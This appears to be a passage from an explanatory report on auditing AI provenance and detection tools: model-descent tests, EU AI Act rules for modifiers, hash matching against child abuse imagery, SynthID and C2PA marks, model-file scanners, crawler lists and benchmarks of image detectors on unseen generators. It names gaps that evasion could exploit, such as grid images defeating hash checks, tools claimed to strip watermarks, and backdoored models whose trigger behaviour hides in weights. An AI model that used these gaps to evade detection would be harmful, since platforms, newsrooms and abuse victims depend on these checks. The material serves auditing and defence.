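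Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, avoid this by judging the candidates together. Their method measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, by shuffling the distances among the candidates many times and counting how often a gap as large appears. If the gap is significant, the method moves that candidate to a list of probable ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when the gap is no longer significant. The list can hold several ancestors, which suits merged models and long chains of fine-tuning.

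The researchers evaluated the method on 455 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a suspect had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, its list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 entries on average. But the method used 100,000 prompts per model by default, compared with 3,000 for Nikolić and colleagues. It needed 15,000 to 70,000 to reach its full accuracy. The main experiments left out chains with three ancestors because few existed.

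Qiu and colleagues also report that rival methods got worse as the list of candidate parents grew. They give a recall of about 0.1 for one rival, REEF, with 50 candidates. They explain that REEF wrongly linked clean models to a parent, so the figure seems to be the share of clean models it correctly cleared. The comparison may be unfair to Nikolić and colleagues, who had designed a version of their test for several possible parents, because Qiu and colleagues ran each rival on one candidate at a time.

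The promised 95% success rate refers to including every true ancestor, and it holds only as the number of prompts becomes very large. It does not cover a parent that was never among the candidates. Qiu and colleagues also suggest using a high p-value as evidence that a model is not a derivative. This goes too far, because a high p-value means that no candidate stood out, which could also happen if retraining had erased the resemblance.

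### Why distillation is the hard case

A student model can learn a great deal from its teacher without inheriting any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a student as independent because it started from its own random weights, so even a perfect version of their test would not link it to its teacher.

Some student models start with weights copied from the teacher. The tests linked DistilGPT-2 to GPT-2, for example, presumably because its developers had reused some of GPT-2's weights before training it to imitate the larger model. In such cases, the test detects the shared weights rather than the imitation, so a positive result isn't evidence that the test can detect distillation.

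Output tests are more likely to detect distillation, since a student model learns to answer as its teacher does. But two unrelated models can also give similar answers because they trained on similar data, and neither output test was designed to distinguish this from distillation. A student may also copy its teacher in only one field, such as mathematics, in which case random prompts would show little resemblance. Nikolić and colleagues looked for lighter changes such as fine-tuning, and neither they nor Qiu and colleagues report separate error rates for distillation. The recall figures from these two studies are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many distilled models a registry is missing.

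Documents may be more useful than tests for tracing distilled models. A description of the student model's training data might mention another model's outputs, and the teacher model's owner may have records of a customer who requested millions of answers. Both sources depend on a company's cooperation, and the student's developer may prefer not to disclose the teacher.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

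A model known to be a derivative may not need its own registry entry. Under the EU's AI Act, that depends partly on whether the person who modified it counts as the *provider* of a new model. The Commission issued guidelines on this in 2025. The main question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

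Suppose an invented model, Alder, took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk. Another company fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio is

(5 × 10^24) / (3 × 10^25) = 1/6.

The company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP to pass the one-third threshold, so it does not become a provider under the compute rule, even if its version behaves very differently from Alder. Even a complete list of providers' models could leave this version out.

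It is less clear whether a large change in behaviour could make the company a provider anyway. CMS calls the one-third figure an indicative rule of thumb, and Technology's Legal Edge describes a case-by-case assessment. Both descriptions would allow this. The company is not a provider under the stricter wording of the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

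Whether the company becomes a provider can also depend on what it knows about the original model's training compute, which developers often don't publish. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier who neither knows nor can estimate that figure should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For Alder, this threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the fine-tune exceeds. The fine-tune would therefore make the company a provider only if it couldn't estimate Alder's compute.

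Small steps can also add up unnoticed, as they can under the 20% margin that McKernon and colleagues proposed for new versions. If three companies in turn each add 5 × 10^24 FLOP, together they add half of Alder's original compute, but none of them is a provider if the rule counts their work separately. Merging and quantisation need little or no training, so they would hardly ever reach the threshold.

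The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that fine-tuning by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle however much compute it uses. Alder's developer could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a new version without creating a new model under the guidelines, while an outside company that did the same would become a provider.

An outsider who does become a provider has to document only the modification, including the added data and compute. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the provider takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A descendant of Alder that crossed the threshold should therefore have its own entry on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models. For the many descendants below the threshold,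 an auditor has to rely on declared parents and descent tests.

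## Checking tools that look for known marks and known files

Tests of descent need thousands of prompts or access to a model's weights, so they are too slow for platforms that have to check every upload as it arrives. These platforms instead use tools that look for files on a list or marks that a generator added. Similar tools look for dangerous code in model files and for AI crawlers on websites. What these tools can find depends on their lists or on which companies take part, so an auditor can often work out what they will miss without testing them.

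### How hash matching works

Hash matching finds copies of files that somebody has already examined:

1. A specialist body confirms that a file is illegal and computes its hash.
2. The body adds the hash to a list and shares the list with platforms, which never need to hold the file itself.
3. Each platform computes the hash of every file that its users upload.
4. If the hash matches one on the list, the platform blocks the file or sends it to a reviewer.

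An *exact hash*, which is also used to identify copies of model files, matches only identical files. A *perceptual hash* depends on how an image looks. In a simple version, a program shrinks the image to a grid of 64 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A smaller copy of the image gives nearly the same string of 64 digits. The tool counts the positions where two strings differ and reports a match if the count is within a set limit.

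A higher limit misses fewer copies but produces more false matches. If unrelated images produced random strings and the list held 6 million hashes, a tool that allowed up to 4 differences would match about one unrelated image in 4.5 million by chance. Allowing up to 8 would raise that to about one in 600. A longer list also produces more chance matches. Actual error rates will differ because real images are not random and many systems use longer codes.

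Neither kind of hash can identify an image that nobody has listed, and a generator can produce a new, unlisted image every few seconds.

### AI-generated child sexual abuse images

This limit matters most for child sexual abuse material, because hash lists are one of the main defences against it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to get such material taken down, recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025. According to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, 4,586 of them (1%) were AI-generated. AI-generated images and videos together totalled 8,029, up 14% on the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

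Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 AI-generated still images for the first half of 2026, which the IWF confirms is more than the total for all of 2025. These figures count what analysts found and assessed, so part of the increase could come from more searching. They also don't show what share of all such images the hash list covers.

The IWF adds an AI-generated image to its main Hash List if people can't distinguish it from a photograph. Cartoon-style and other non-photographic images go on a separate list, so a platform that checks only the Hash List will miss them even after an analyst has found them. In 2025 the IWF also counted 180 AI-generated files that each combined several pictures, usually in a grid. Hash checks can also miss pictures combined this way, because a hash of the whole file will generally not match the hashes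 of the pictures inside it.

Offenders also use photographs of real victims to train generators, which then produce new images of the same children. Checking against a list of known files can miss all of the new images, even if the list includes every known photograph of the child.

Human reviewers can't easily spot the AI images these tools miss. The IWF's analysts used to look for an overly polished finish, but in 2025 they found this no longer worked because many AI images were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. Platforms, though, more urgently need to know whether a file shows abuse, which doesn't depend on who or what made it.

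### What classifiers add

A *classifier* trained on examples can flag abuse in a file that is on no list. Thorn, an American non-profit, sells a tool called Safer that combines a classifier with hash matching. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that in 2025 the tool matched 1,458,545 files to known hashes, while its classifier flagged more than 3.84 million others as possible new material. The classifier found about 72% of the suspected files.

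Those classifier results are unconfirmed and come from the organisation that makes the tool. But even if only 38% of them were correct, the classifier would have found as many files as the hash list did, assuming every hash match was right. Thorn doesn't break the total down into AI-generated and other material, so we can't use the total to estimate how much AI-generated material the hashes missed.

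Once a reviewer confirms a new file, its hash can go into a shared library, and platforms can then match later copies with little computation. Safer's library gained 1.6 million image hashes in 2025, bringing the total to 6.3 million. A platform that checked its stored files before these hashes were added would need to check them again to find any new matches.

The number of files a tool flags is a poor guide to its recall. Safer flagged about 13 of every million files in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Thorn (2026) reports 1,399,479 suspected files out of 1.1 trillion, or about 1.3 per million. The tenfold drop could mean that the tool missed more abuse material, or that new customers submitted huge collections that contained very little of it. An auditor would need a test set of confirmed files to tell which.

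### When hash matches look like AI images

American companies report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), using a form with a box labeled "Generative AI". In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. News coverage presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how Bloomberg's reporters later discovered that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data and reporting matches to hashes of known material. None of Amazon's 380,000 reports concerned AI-generated images, so at least 78% of the total did not. Amazon also said it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold for matches, which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

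According to NCMEC's later full-year breakdown, *The Work Never Stops* (2026), 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports came from Amazon and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Just over 7,000 reports, or about 0.5%, involved users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. The number involving AI-made or AI-altered material is probably higher, because another 145,000 reports involved people using AI tools to alter existing abuse files and 133,000 gave too little information to classify.

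A single checkbox covered both old photographs in training data and new images from a generator. Before using a total of such reports to judge a hash list, an auditor should find out which tool produced them. If the tool was a hash matcher, the reports can't show how many unlisted images exist.

### How watermarks and signed records work

Some companies mark their generators' output at the source. For an image, SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, works roughly as follows:

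1. The generator's software makes small changes to the pixels, in a pattern that people can't see.
2. The image circulates with the pattern inside it.
3. A detector built for that pattern measures whether it is present and reports the result.

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record instead:

1. A camera or program writes a record of how it made or edited the file.
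2. It adds a hash of the content and signs the record with a secret key.
3. A checking tool verifies the signature, confirms that it trusts the signer and recomputes the hash to see whether the content has changed.

OpenAI puts both a signed record and a watermark on its images because the record can hold more information, while the watermark is more likely to survive handling such as a screenshot. Even a valid signature does not prove that a picture shows a real event.

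A positive result can also be ambiguous. OpenAI describes its public checking tool as a test of whether its products *processed* a file, and its help page says that a detected signal can mean the content was merely exported from them. A genuine photograph edited in ChatGPT could therefore carry a mark, and a newsroom that received it would still have to find out what the edit changed.

### Who adds marks, and who can read them

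Google announced SynthID in August 2023 for a small group of customers. By 19 May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, up from 10 billion pieces of content a year earlier, according to PPC Land. This growth is weak evidence of coverage, because there is no matching count of all AI-generated images and videos.

InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs have also adopted SynthID. OpenAI extended its use from images to audio in July 2026, and in October announced it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. Images that OpenAI's tools produced before it adopted SynthID have no SynthID watermark, though newer ones do.

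Anyone can use the main checking tools, but they read different marks.

| Tool | Marks it looks for | Whose content it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID in images, video and audio | Google and partners, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow |
| Google's Gemini app | SynthID and C2PA records | Google's AI for SynthID; files with C2PA records |
| OpenAI's verification tool | SynthID and C2PA records in images, audio and PDFs | OpenAI only |

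The list of partners comes from Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, and EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, describes the C2PA check in Gemini. The Gemini app allows about 10 image checks a day, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, so an audit of 1,000 images would take about 100 days. OpenAI offers programmatic access, which would suit an audit better.

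Google also sells a separate AI Content Detection API, which classifies images by traces in their pixels instead of reading a mark. It is a learned detector, so its coverage depends on how well it handles images from generators it wasn't trained on. Auditors should therefore not combine its results with those of the SynthID tools.

### Why a missing mark is not evidence of human origin

A tool that reads marks can find an AI image only if the generator added a mark, the mark survived and the tool can read it. In an invented example, 70% of AI images come from generators that add marks, and 80% of marks survive ordinary handling. Recall is then at most

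0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, or 56%.

Even a watermark that always survived would raise recall only from 56% to 70%, because the other 30% of AI images never had a mark. Recall will be lower than 56% if the tool reads only some companies' marks. If those companies make 25% of AI images, for instance, and 80% of their marks survive, recall can be at most 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 images, 300 of them AI-generated, and uses a tool that reaches the 56% limit and never finds a mark on a genuine photograph. The tool identifies 168 of the AI images. The other 832 images have no detectable mark, and 132 of them (16%) are AI-generated. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-generated from 30% to 16%, which is useful but far from proof that the image is a genuine photograph.

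If half of the newsroom's images were AI-generated, the same tool would find no mark in 720 images, and 220 of those (31%) would be AI-generated. What "no mark found" means therefore depends on where the tool is used. The result would be least informative where most of the fakes come from generators that don't add marks.

Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* points out that many open-source and independently trained models belong to that group. OpenAI is suitably cautious about its own tool, which does not reach a definite conclusion when it finds no metadata or watermark, according to a company statement in TechYes' *Openai synthid content credentials c2pa expansion*.

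An independent audit should measure which generators add readable marks separately from how many marks survive sharing, because the two problems need different remedies. The auditor could choose generators in proportion to their use, including open-source ones, and make a set of images with each. The auditor could then check the images for marks immediately, and again after they have passed through common apps and platforms.

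The second test may still overestimate how often marks survive on material from people who want to hide its origin. EBU Spotlight notes that internet users have made tools that they claim remove SynthID. To allow for this, an auditor can also test images found in circulation that other evidence has shown to be AI-generated, and report the share that still carry a mark.

### Marking duties in the EU and China

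Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act should increase participation by requiring providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to add machine-readable marks to the output. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to this duty, although enforcing it against scattered volunteers may be difficult.

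The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that day. In its July amendment, the European Union gave providers of older systems four more months to adapt, and the law firm Cooley puts their deadline at 2 December 2026.

The delay can greatly reduce coverage even if every company obeys the law. Suppose that in October 2026 older systems make 90% of AI images, and half of those images carry marks. If newer systems make the other 10% and mark everything, participation is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55%. If 80% of marks survive, recall is at most 44%. If all systems comply after 2 December, that limit rises to 80% for new images, but unmarked images from earlier years will still be in circulation.

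Signing the voluntary code on marking does not prove that a company complies. The European Union's amendment notes that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. An auditor should test the output of the roughly 180 signatories instead of assuming that they all mark it.

From 2 December the Act also bans placing AI systems on the market if they are intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or if they can foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. If it works, the ban will reduce the number of new images that no hash list contains, but it won't help platforms recognise the ones people still make.

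China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and also give platforms a role. Services that generate content must add a visible label in many cases and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A platform that receives a file then has to check the metadata and tell its users which of three situations applies:

- the file has a hidden label, so it is AI-generated;
- the file has no hidden label, but the person who posted it declares that AI made it, so it may be AI-generated;
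- there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform finds traces of AI, so it is suspected to be AI-generated.

The three levels show users how strong the evidence is, which a plain "AI" label would not. A file with no label, no declaration and no detectable traces still receives no warning, so Chinese users can't treat a missing warning as proof of human origin either. The rules also let a user request a copy without the visible label if the service has explained the user's responsibilities and keeps a record of the request. An audit that looked only for visible labels would wrongly count such a copy as noncompliant.

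### Scanners for model files

People who download AI models face a different risk, which is that the file may contain harmful code. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can store instructions that run as soon as someone loads the model. A typical scanner

1. reads the file without running it;
2. lists the functions that the file would call;
3. compares them with a list of functions known to be dangerous, such as those that start other programs;
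4. warns the user if it finds one.

"No threats found" means only that the scanner found none of the threats on its list. The scanner will miss a harmful function that isn't listed, and it may be unable to examine a format that its developers did not plan for. It also can't find harmful behaviour that a model has learned, such as writing insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears, because that behaviour is in the model's weights and the file may contain no suspicious code.

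An auditor checking a claim such as "we scan every model" should therefore ask which formats the scanner can open and when its list was last updated. A scanner can open every file and still miss harmful ones. If it opens all 1,000 files in a collection but recognises only 12 of the 20 harmful ones, it has scanned 100% of the files, but its recall, the share of harmful files it finds, is 60%.

### Lists of AI crawlers and agents

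Website owners use lists to control AI *crawlers*, programs that collect pages for AI companies. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that names crawlers and the pages they may not visit. A well-behaved crawler reads the file first and follows it. The site can also enforce a block by refusing requests that come with a name on its own list.

Both methods depend on crawlers identifying themselves. A new crawler may not be on the list yet, and an undeclared one may send the same name as an ordinary web browser. An AI agent that uses a person's browser to shop or book a ticket can look just like that person. Some companies also use different names for collecting training data, for search and for visits at a user's request, so blocking one name may not block the others.

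Names can also produce false matches, because any program can claim to be a well-known crawler. A site can reduce this error by checking whether the request comes from an internet address published by the company that runs the crawler, or carries that company's digital signature.

Suppose a site logs 10,000 requests in a day, and 2,000 of them carry the names of AI crawlers. If 100 of those turn out to be impostors, the other 1,900 are confirmed requests from declared crawlers, so AI accounts for at least 19% of the site's traffic. The 8,000 requests without an AI crawler's name may come from people, undeclared crawlers or agents, and the list can't show how many come from each.

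### Deny-lists and allow-lists

All of these tools can use a list as either a *deny-list*, which blocks only the items on it, or an *allow-list*, which accepts only the items on it. Hash lists of abuse material and most crawler lists are deny-lists.

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 model files, of which 10 are harmful. Its deny-list recognises 6 of the harmful files and lets the other 4 through, along with all 990 safe ones. An allow-list that recognises 900 of the safe files would stop all 10 harmful ones but also 90 safe ones. Switching to the allow-list would raise recall from 60% to 100% and the false-positive rate from 0% to about 9%.

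Unlike a deny-list, which lets anything new through until somebody adds it, an allow-list blocks anything that nobody has approved. Allow-lists are often practical for model files because loading ordinary weights requires few functions. A company can permit only those functions, or accept only formats that store numbers and no runnable code. Neither measure would stop a model with harmful behaviour in its weights.

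An allow-list would work badly for photographs at present because most genuine ones have no C2PA record. A newsroom that accepted only photographs with a record would reject most of what eyewitnesses send. Some cameras do add them. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach one to every picture from their built-in camera app, according to 9to5Google, and a newsroom could treat a valid record as good evidence that the file came from such a camera. It could process photographs with a valid record quickly and investigate the rest without assuming they are fake.

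Platforms can't use an allow-list of approved images to keep out child abuse material, because people upload new, harmless pictures all the time. Platforms must either let unlisted images through or judge them another way, which is why they add classifiers to their hash lists.

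## Testing image, video and speech detectors on unseen generators

When a file is on no list and carries no readable mark, a platform or newsroom has to rely on a detector trained on examples. Tests on the generators in its training data can't show how it handles newer ones, so an auditor needs images from generators not used to build it.

### Why trained detectors miss new generators

The standard explanation comes from *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023). They studied a detector that other researchers had trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They tested the detector on two other GANs, CycleGAN and GauGAN, and on three newer generators.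 Two of the newer ones, LDM and Guided, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

| Test generator | Genuine images labelled real | AI images labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| LDM | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

On the last three, average accuracy was about 52%, close to chance, because the detector labelled almost every image real and half of the images were genuine.

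GAN images tend to contain a repeating fine pattern, which shows up when software separates an image's fine detail from its coarse shapes. Diffusion images and photographs lacked this pattern. Ojha and colleagues think the detector learned to look for the pattern and little else, since that was enough to sort its training images. It then classified anything without the pattern as "real", which they call a "sink class".

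One approach uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model that learned to match 400 million images with their captions and was never trained to spot fakes. In one version, the detector uses CLIP to find the training image most similar to the new one and copies its label. The approach raised accuracy on newer types of generator by 25.9 percentage points, even though ProGAN was still the only source of AI examples.

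Later tests support the explanation more than the remedy. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that Ojha and colleagues' detector had limited ability to recognise images from current generators, and that many other detectors are biased towards labelling images as real. *SciFigDetect* (2026) reports the same bias when existing detectors judge AI-made scientific figures, whose subject matter is also unfamiliar to them.

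### What one new generator does to five detectors

In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on human art and on images from two older diffusion models. They then tested the detectors on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model with a different internal design.

To keep the subject matter similar, the researchers took 10,000 human artworks in ten styles that the detectors had not seen. Software described each picture, and Stable Diffusion made a new picture from the description. They chose each detector's threshold using the older generators and kept it fixed, as an operator unaware of a new generator would.

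| Detector | Recall, known generators | Recall, new generator | False-positive rate, new test | AUC, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 56.8% | 0.2% | 0.97 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 55.6% | 2.7% | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 4.3% | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 46.2% | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 41.9% | 8.2% | 0.80 |

The best detector, a simple classifier on top of the CLIP model that Ojha and colleagues used, still missed 43% of the new images, so general-purpose features are not enough on their own. The false-positive rates barely changed from the earlier test, so they did not reveal the drop in recall.

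The AUC values in the last column complicate the sink-class account. *AUC* is the probability that a random AI image gets a higher score than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The CLIP detector's AUC was 0.97, so it still ranked most of the new images above most human art. The new images' scores had fallen, many of them below the threshold, but the images still contained traces that the detector could pick up.

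This suggests a partial fix that requires no images from the new generator. An operator willing to accept false alarms on 1% of human art could raise recall by lowering the CLIP detector's threshold until false alarms reached that rate. Thakur and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Recall also depended on style. Averaged over the five detectors, it was 34% for Realism and 76% for ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock style. Thakur and colleagues attribute the high figure to flat colours and bold outlines. Another possible reason is that Stable Diffusion imitates ukiyo-e badly, since its pictures in that style were statistically the furthest from the human originals. Either way, these detectors would have much higher recall on a test set of mostly ukiyo-e images than on one of mostly Realist images.

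### How to build the test

A test on unseen generators takes six steps:

1. Find out which generators the developers used to train and tune the detector, and remove those generators and their close relatives from the test.
2. Set a cut-off date, and test on generators released after it.
3. Match the genuine and AI items in subject matter, size and file format.
4. Choose the threshold that gives an agreed false-positive rate on a separate set of genuine items.
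5. Measure recall for each generator separately.
6. Report the average, the worst result and the number of generators tested.

Removing related generators matters because they often leave similar traces. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) compared detectors on 18 generators and found that detectors trained on one GAN generally did well on other GANs but much worse on diffusion models. Testing a detector on a generator related to one it was trained on will therefore usually overestimate its recall on an unrelated generator.

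A test that holds out whole families of generators still needs to split them by date. If a detector were trained on generators from 2025 and tested on an unrelated one from 2022, the test generator would be unseen but probably easier to detect than anything released next year. *AI-GenBench* (2025) orders generators by release date, trains detectors on one period and tests them on the next. It then adds the newer generators to the training data and repeats the process, much as a developer would update a product.

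Matching the real and AI-generated files on properties such as format prevents a detector from passing a test by relying on those properties. If all the photographs were JPEG files and all the AI images were PNG files, a program that only read the file type would score 100%, but it would misclassify any AI image saved as a JPEG.

Even careful benchmarks can leave incidental differences between real and AI images. Jiang and colleagues matched the subjects by generating images from descriptions of real photographs, but their real images average 512 by 512 pixels and their AI images 777 by 774. Detectors may respond to the difference in size as well as to a generator's traces.

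Setting detectors to the same false-positive rate makes them comparable, but estimating that rate precisely takes many genuine items. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 genuine photographs, the estimated rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 flags in 10,000 photographs, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The photographs should also resemble those the customer receives, because a rate measured on studio portraits may not hold for blurred phone pictures.

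A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error changed. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), which introduced the AIGIBench benchmark, examined the common practice of cropping images before testing them. Cropping improved overall accuracy mainly because detectors correctly identified more genuine images, so a buyer who saw only the overall figure could mistake the gain for better detection of AI images.

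Averages hide poor results on individual generators in the same way. If a detector catches 95% of the images from each of nine generators and 5% from a tenth, its average recall is still 86%.

### How many generators a test needs

When a claim is about unseen generators, the sample size is the number of generators tested, regardless of how many images come from each. The 10,000 Stable Diffusion images in Thakur and colleagues' test are enough to estimate the CLIP detector's recall on that generator to within about one percentage point, but they count as only one observation about new generators in general.

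To calculate what a larger sample can show, an auditor first has to define a pass, such as recall of at least 80% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Let *q* be the share of all unseen generators on which the detector would fail. If the auditor draws *n* generators at random, the probability that the detector passes on every one is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 26% and *n* is 10, this comes to 0.74^10, or about 5%. So if the detector passes all ten tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it would fail on at most 26% of such generators. In general, the upper limit after *n* passes and no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

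| Generators tested, all passed | Share that could still defeat the detector (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure in 10 raises the limit to 39%, and one in 59 raises it to about 8%. A detector with one failure would need 92 passes to bring the limit down to 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the generators are independent draws, but closely related generators are not. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports the accuracy of 12 detectors on 33 generators. Each detector's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.3 is within 0.9 percentage points of its accuracy on 1.4, so testing on both adds almost nothing to testing on one. However, generators with the same brand name can also produce very different results. One detector, PatchCraft, was 86% accurate on Stable Diffusion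 1.3 and 39% accurate on Stable Diffusion 3. An auditor should count Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4 as one generator and Stable Diffusion 3 as another.

Few tests choose their generators at random, either. Researchers use the ones they can download or afford to query, which probably favours popular and well-documented models. The limit then applies only to generators of that kind. It also counts every generator equally, although 5% of generators could produce most of the images on a particular platform.

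The assumption can't hold for future generators, because nobody can draw a random sample from models that don't exist yet. A detector might pass on 59 generators drawn at random from those available in January and fail on the first one released in February, if that generator builds images differently. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, treats success on held-out generators as important evidence about future ones but not as a guarantee. The auditor should therefore date each result and repeat the test as new generators come out.

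### What the large image tests found

In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open detection methods as most customers would use them, without retraining or adjusting the threshold. Some methods had more than one release, so they ran 23 detectors in total, on 12 datasets with images from 291 generators.

According to the paper's abstract, mean accuracy ranged from 75.0% for the best detector, Community-Forensics, to 37.5% for the worst, CNNSpot, an older detector trained on GAN images. A table in the paper lists the best detector's mean accuracy as 78.0%, perhaps because it leaves out two other versions of Community-Forensics.

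No detector was best on every dataset. The detector SAFE scored 99.8% on one dataset and 3.2% on another. Detector rankings on different datasets were sometimes almost unrelated, with a correlation as low as 0.01. A customer who picked the winner of a published comparison could easily get a detector that works poorly on their own images.

Accuracy varied just as much between generators. Averaged over the detectors, it was 87% on ProGAN and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 24% on Midjourney v7, 21% on Flux Dev, 19% on Imagen 4 and 18% on Firefly v4. These figures are probably recall, the share of generated images detected, because a detector that called every image real would still have 50% accuracy on an equal mix of real and generated images.

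Average accuracy was below 50% for 64 of the 291 generators (22%). If a detector failed on 22% of generators, testing it on ten random ones would reveal no failures about one time in 12 (0.78^10 ≈ 0.08).

Average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. Detectors are more likely to have been trained on images from the older generators, so the whole drop can't be attributed to newer images being harder to detect. A few detectors remained almost perfect on many recent generators.

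Ren and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, which gave some a lower accuracy than they could have reached. In several cases, AUC was above 0.8 while accuracy was below 50%, so the detector ranked the images well but the threshold was wrong. An operator with a few thousand genuine photographs could correct some of this by adjusting the threshold.

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark has images from seven current generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. They discarded images that a program rated as unattractive. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of genuine images that the detector labels as genuine. Detectors that had scored 91% to 96% on GenImage, an older benchmark, scored 52% to 79% on the new images.

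At a false-positive rate of 1%, a balanced accuracy of 79% would mean a recall of 59%, and 52% would mean a recall of 5%. The lower figure is close to what Ojha and colleagues saw in 2023, when a detector labelled nearly every image from an unfamiliar generator as real.

A second set contains real photographs that an AI tool had partly edited, for instance by removing or replacing an object. Balanced accuracy on this set was 43% to 67%, so some detectors did worse than guessing. Most of each picture is genuine, so there is little AI-generated content to detect. A vendor's recall on fully generated images therefore can't be assumed to apply to edited ones.

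The high scores that developers published were mostly accurate for the images they used, but those images were too easy. *DetectZoo* (2026) reran 15 image detectors on five test sets, and most results agreed closely with the published ones. On Chameleon, a set of highly realistic images, every detector did substantially worse, often performing close to chance.

Benchmarks also become outdated. AIGIBench tested in 2025 whether reported accuracies above 95% meant that the problem was solved, and found that reliability dropped sharply in practical settings. Its newest generator dates from 2024, according to Jiang and colleagues, so passing AIGIBench today would show only that a detector can handle generators at least two years old.

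### Why the best competition scores are so much higher

The results of a 2026 competition seem to contradict all this. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 teams submitted valid detectors and that the top two teams reached an AUC of 0.997 on unaltered images.

The organisers designed the test well. They gave the teams images from 20 open generators and reserved the commercial generators and most of the strongest open ones for validation and testing. The full dataset covers 42 generators. The organisers matched the AI images to real photographs in subject, size, proportions and JPEG compression. They then applied up to five distortions, such as blurring, noise and compression, to half of the test images.

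However, teams could bring their own training data. The organisers had held out Qwen-Image and models from the Nano Banana family from the official training set, but the winner, MICV, trained on millions of images it had gathered, including some from Qwen-Image and Nano Banana Pro. The runner-up also trained on images from Qwen-Image.

| Team | Training data | AUC, unaltered images | AUC, distorted images |
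|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | Official set, public datasets, images from current open and commercial generators | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ant International | Official set, public datasets, images from current open generators | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Shallow Real | Official set and the Community Forensics dataset | 0.995 | 0.834 |
| Reagvis Labs | Official set only | 0.945 | 0.860 |

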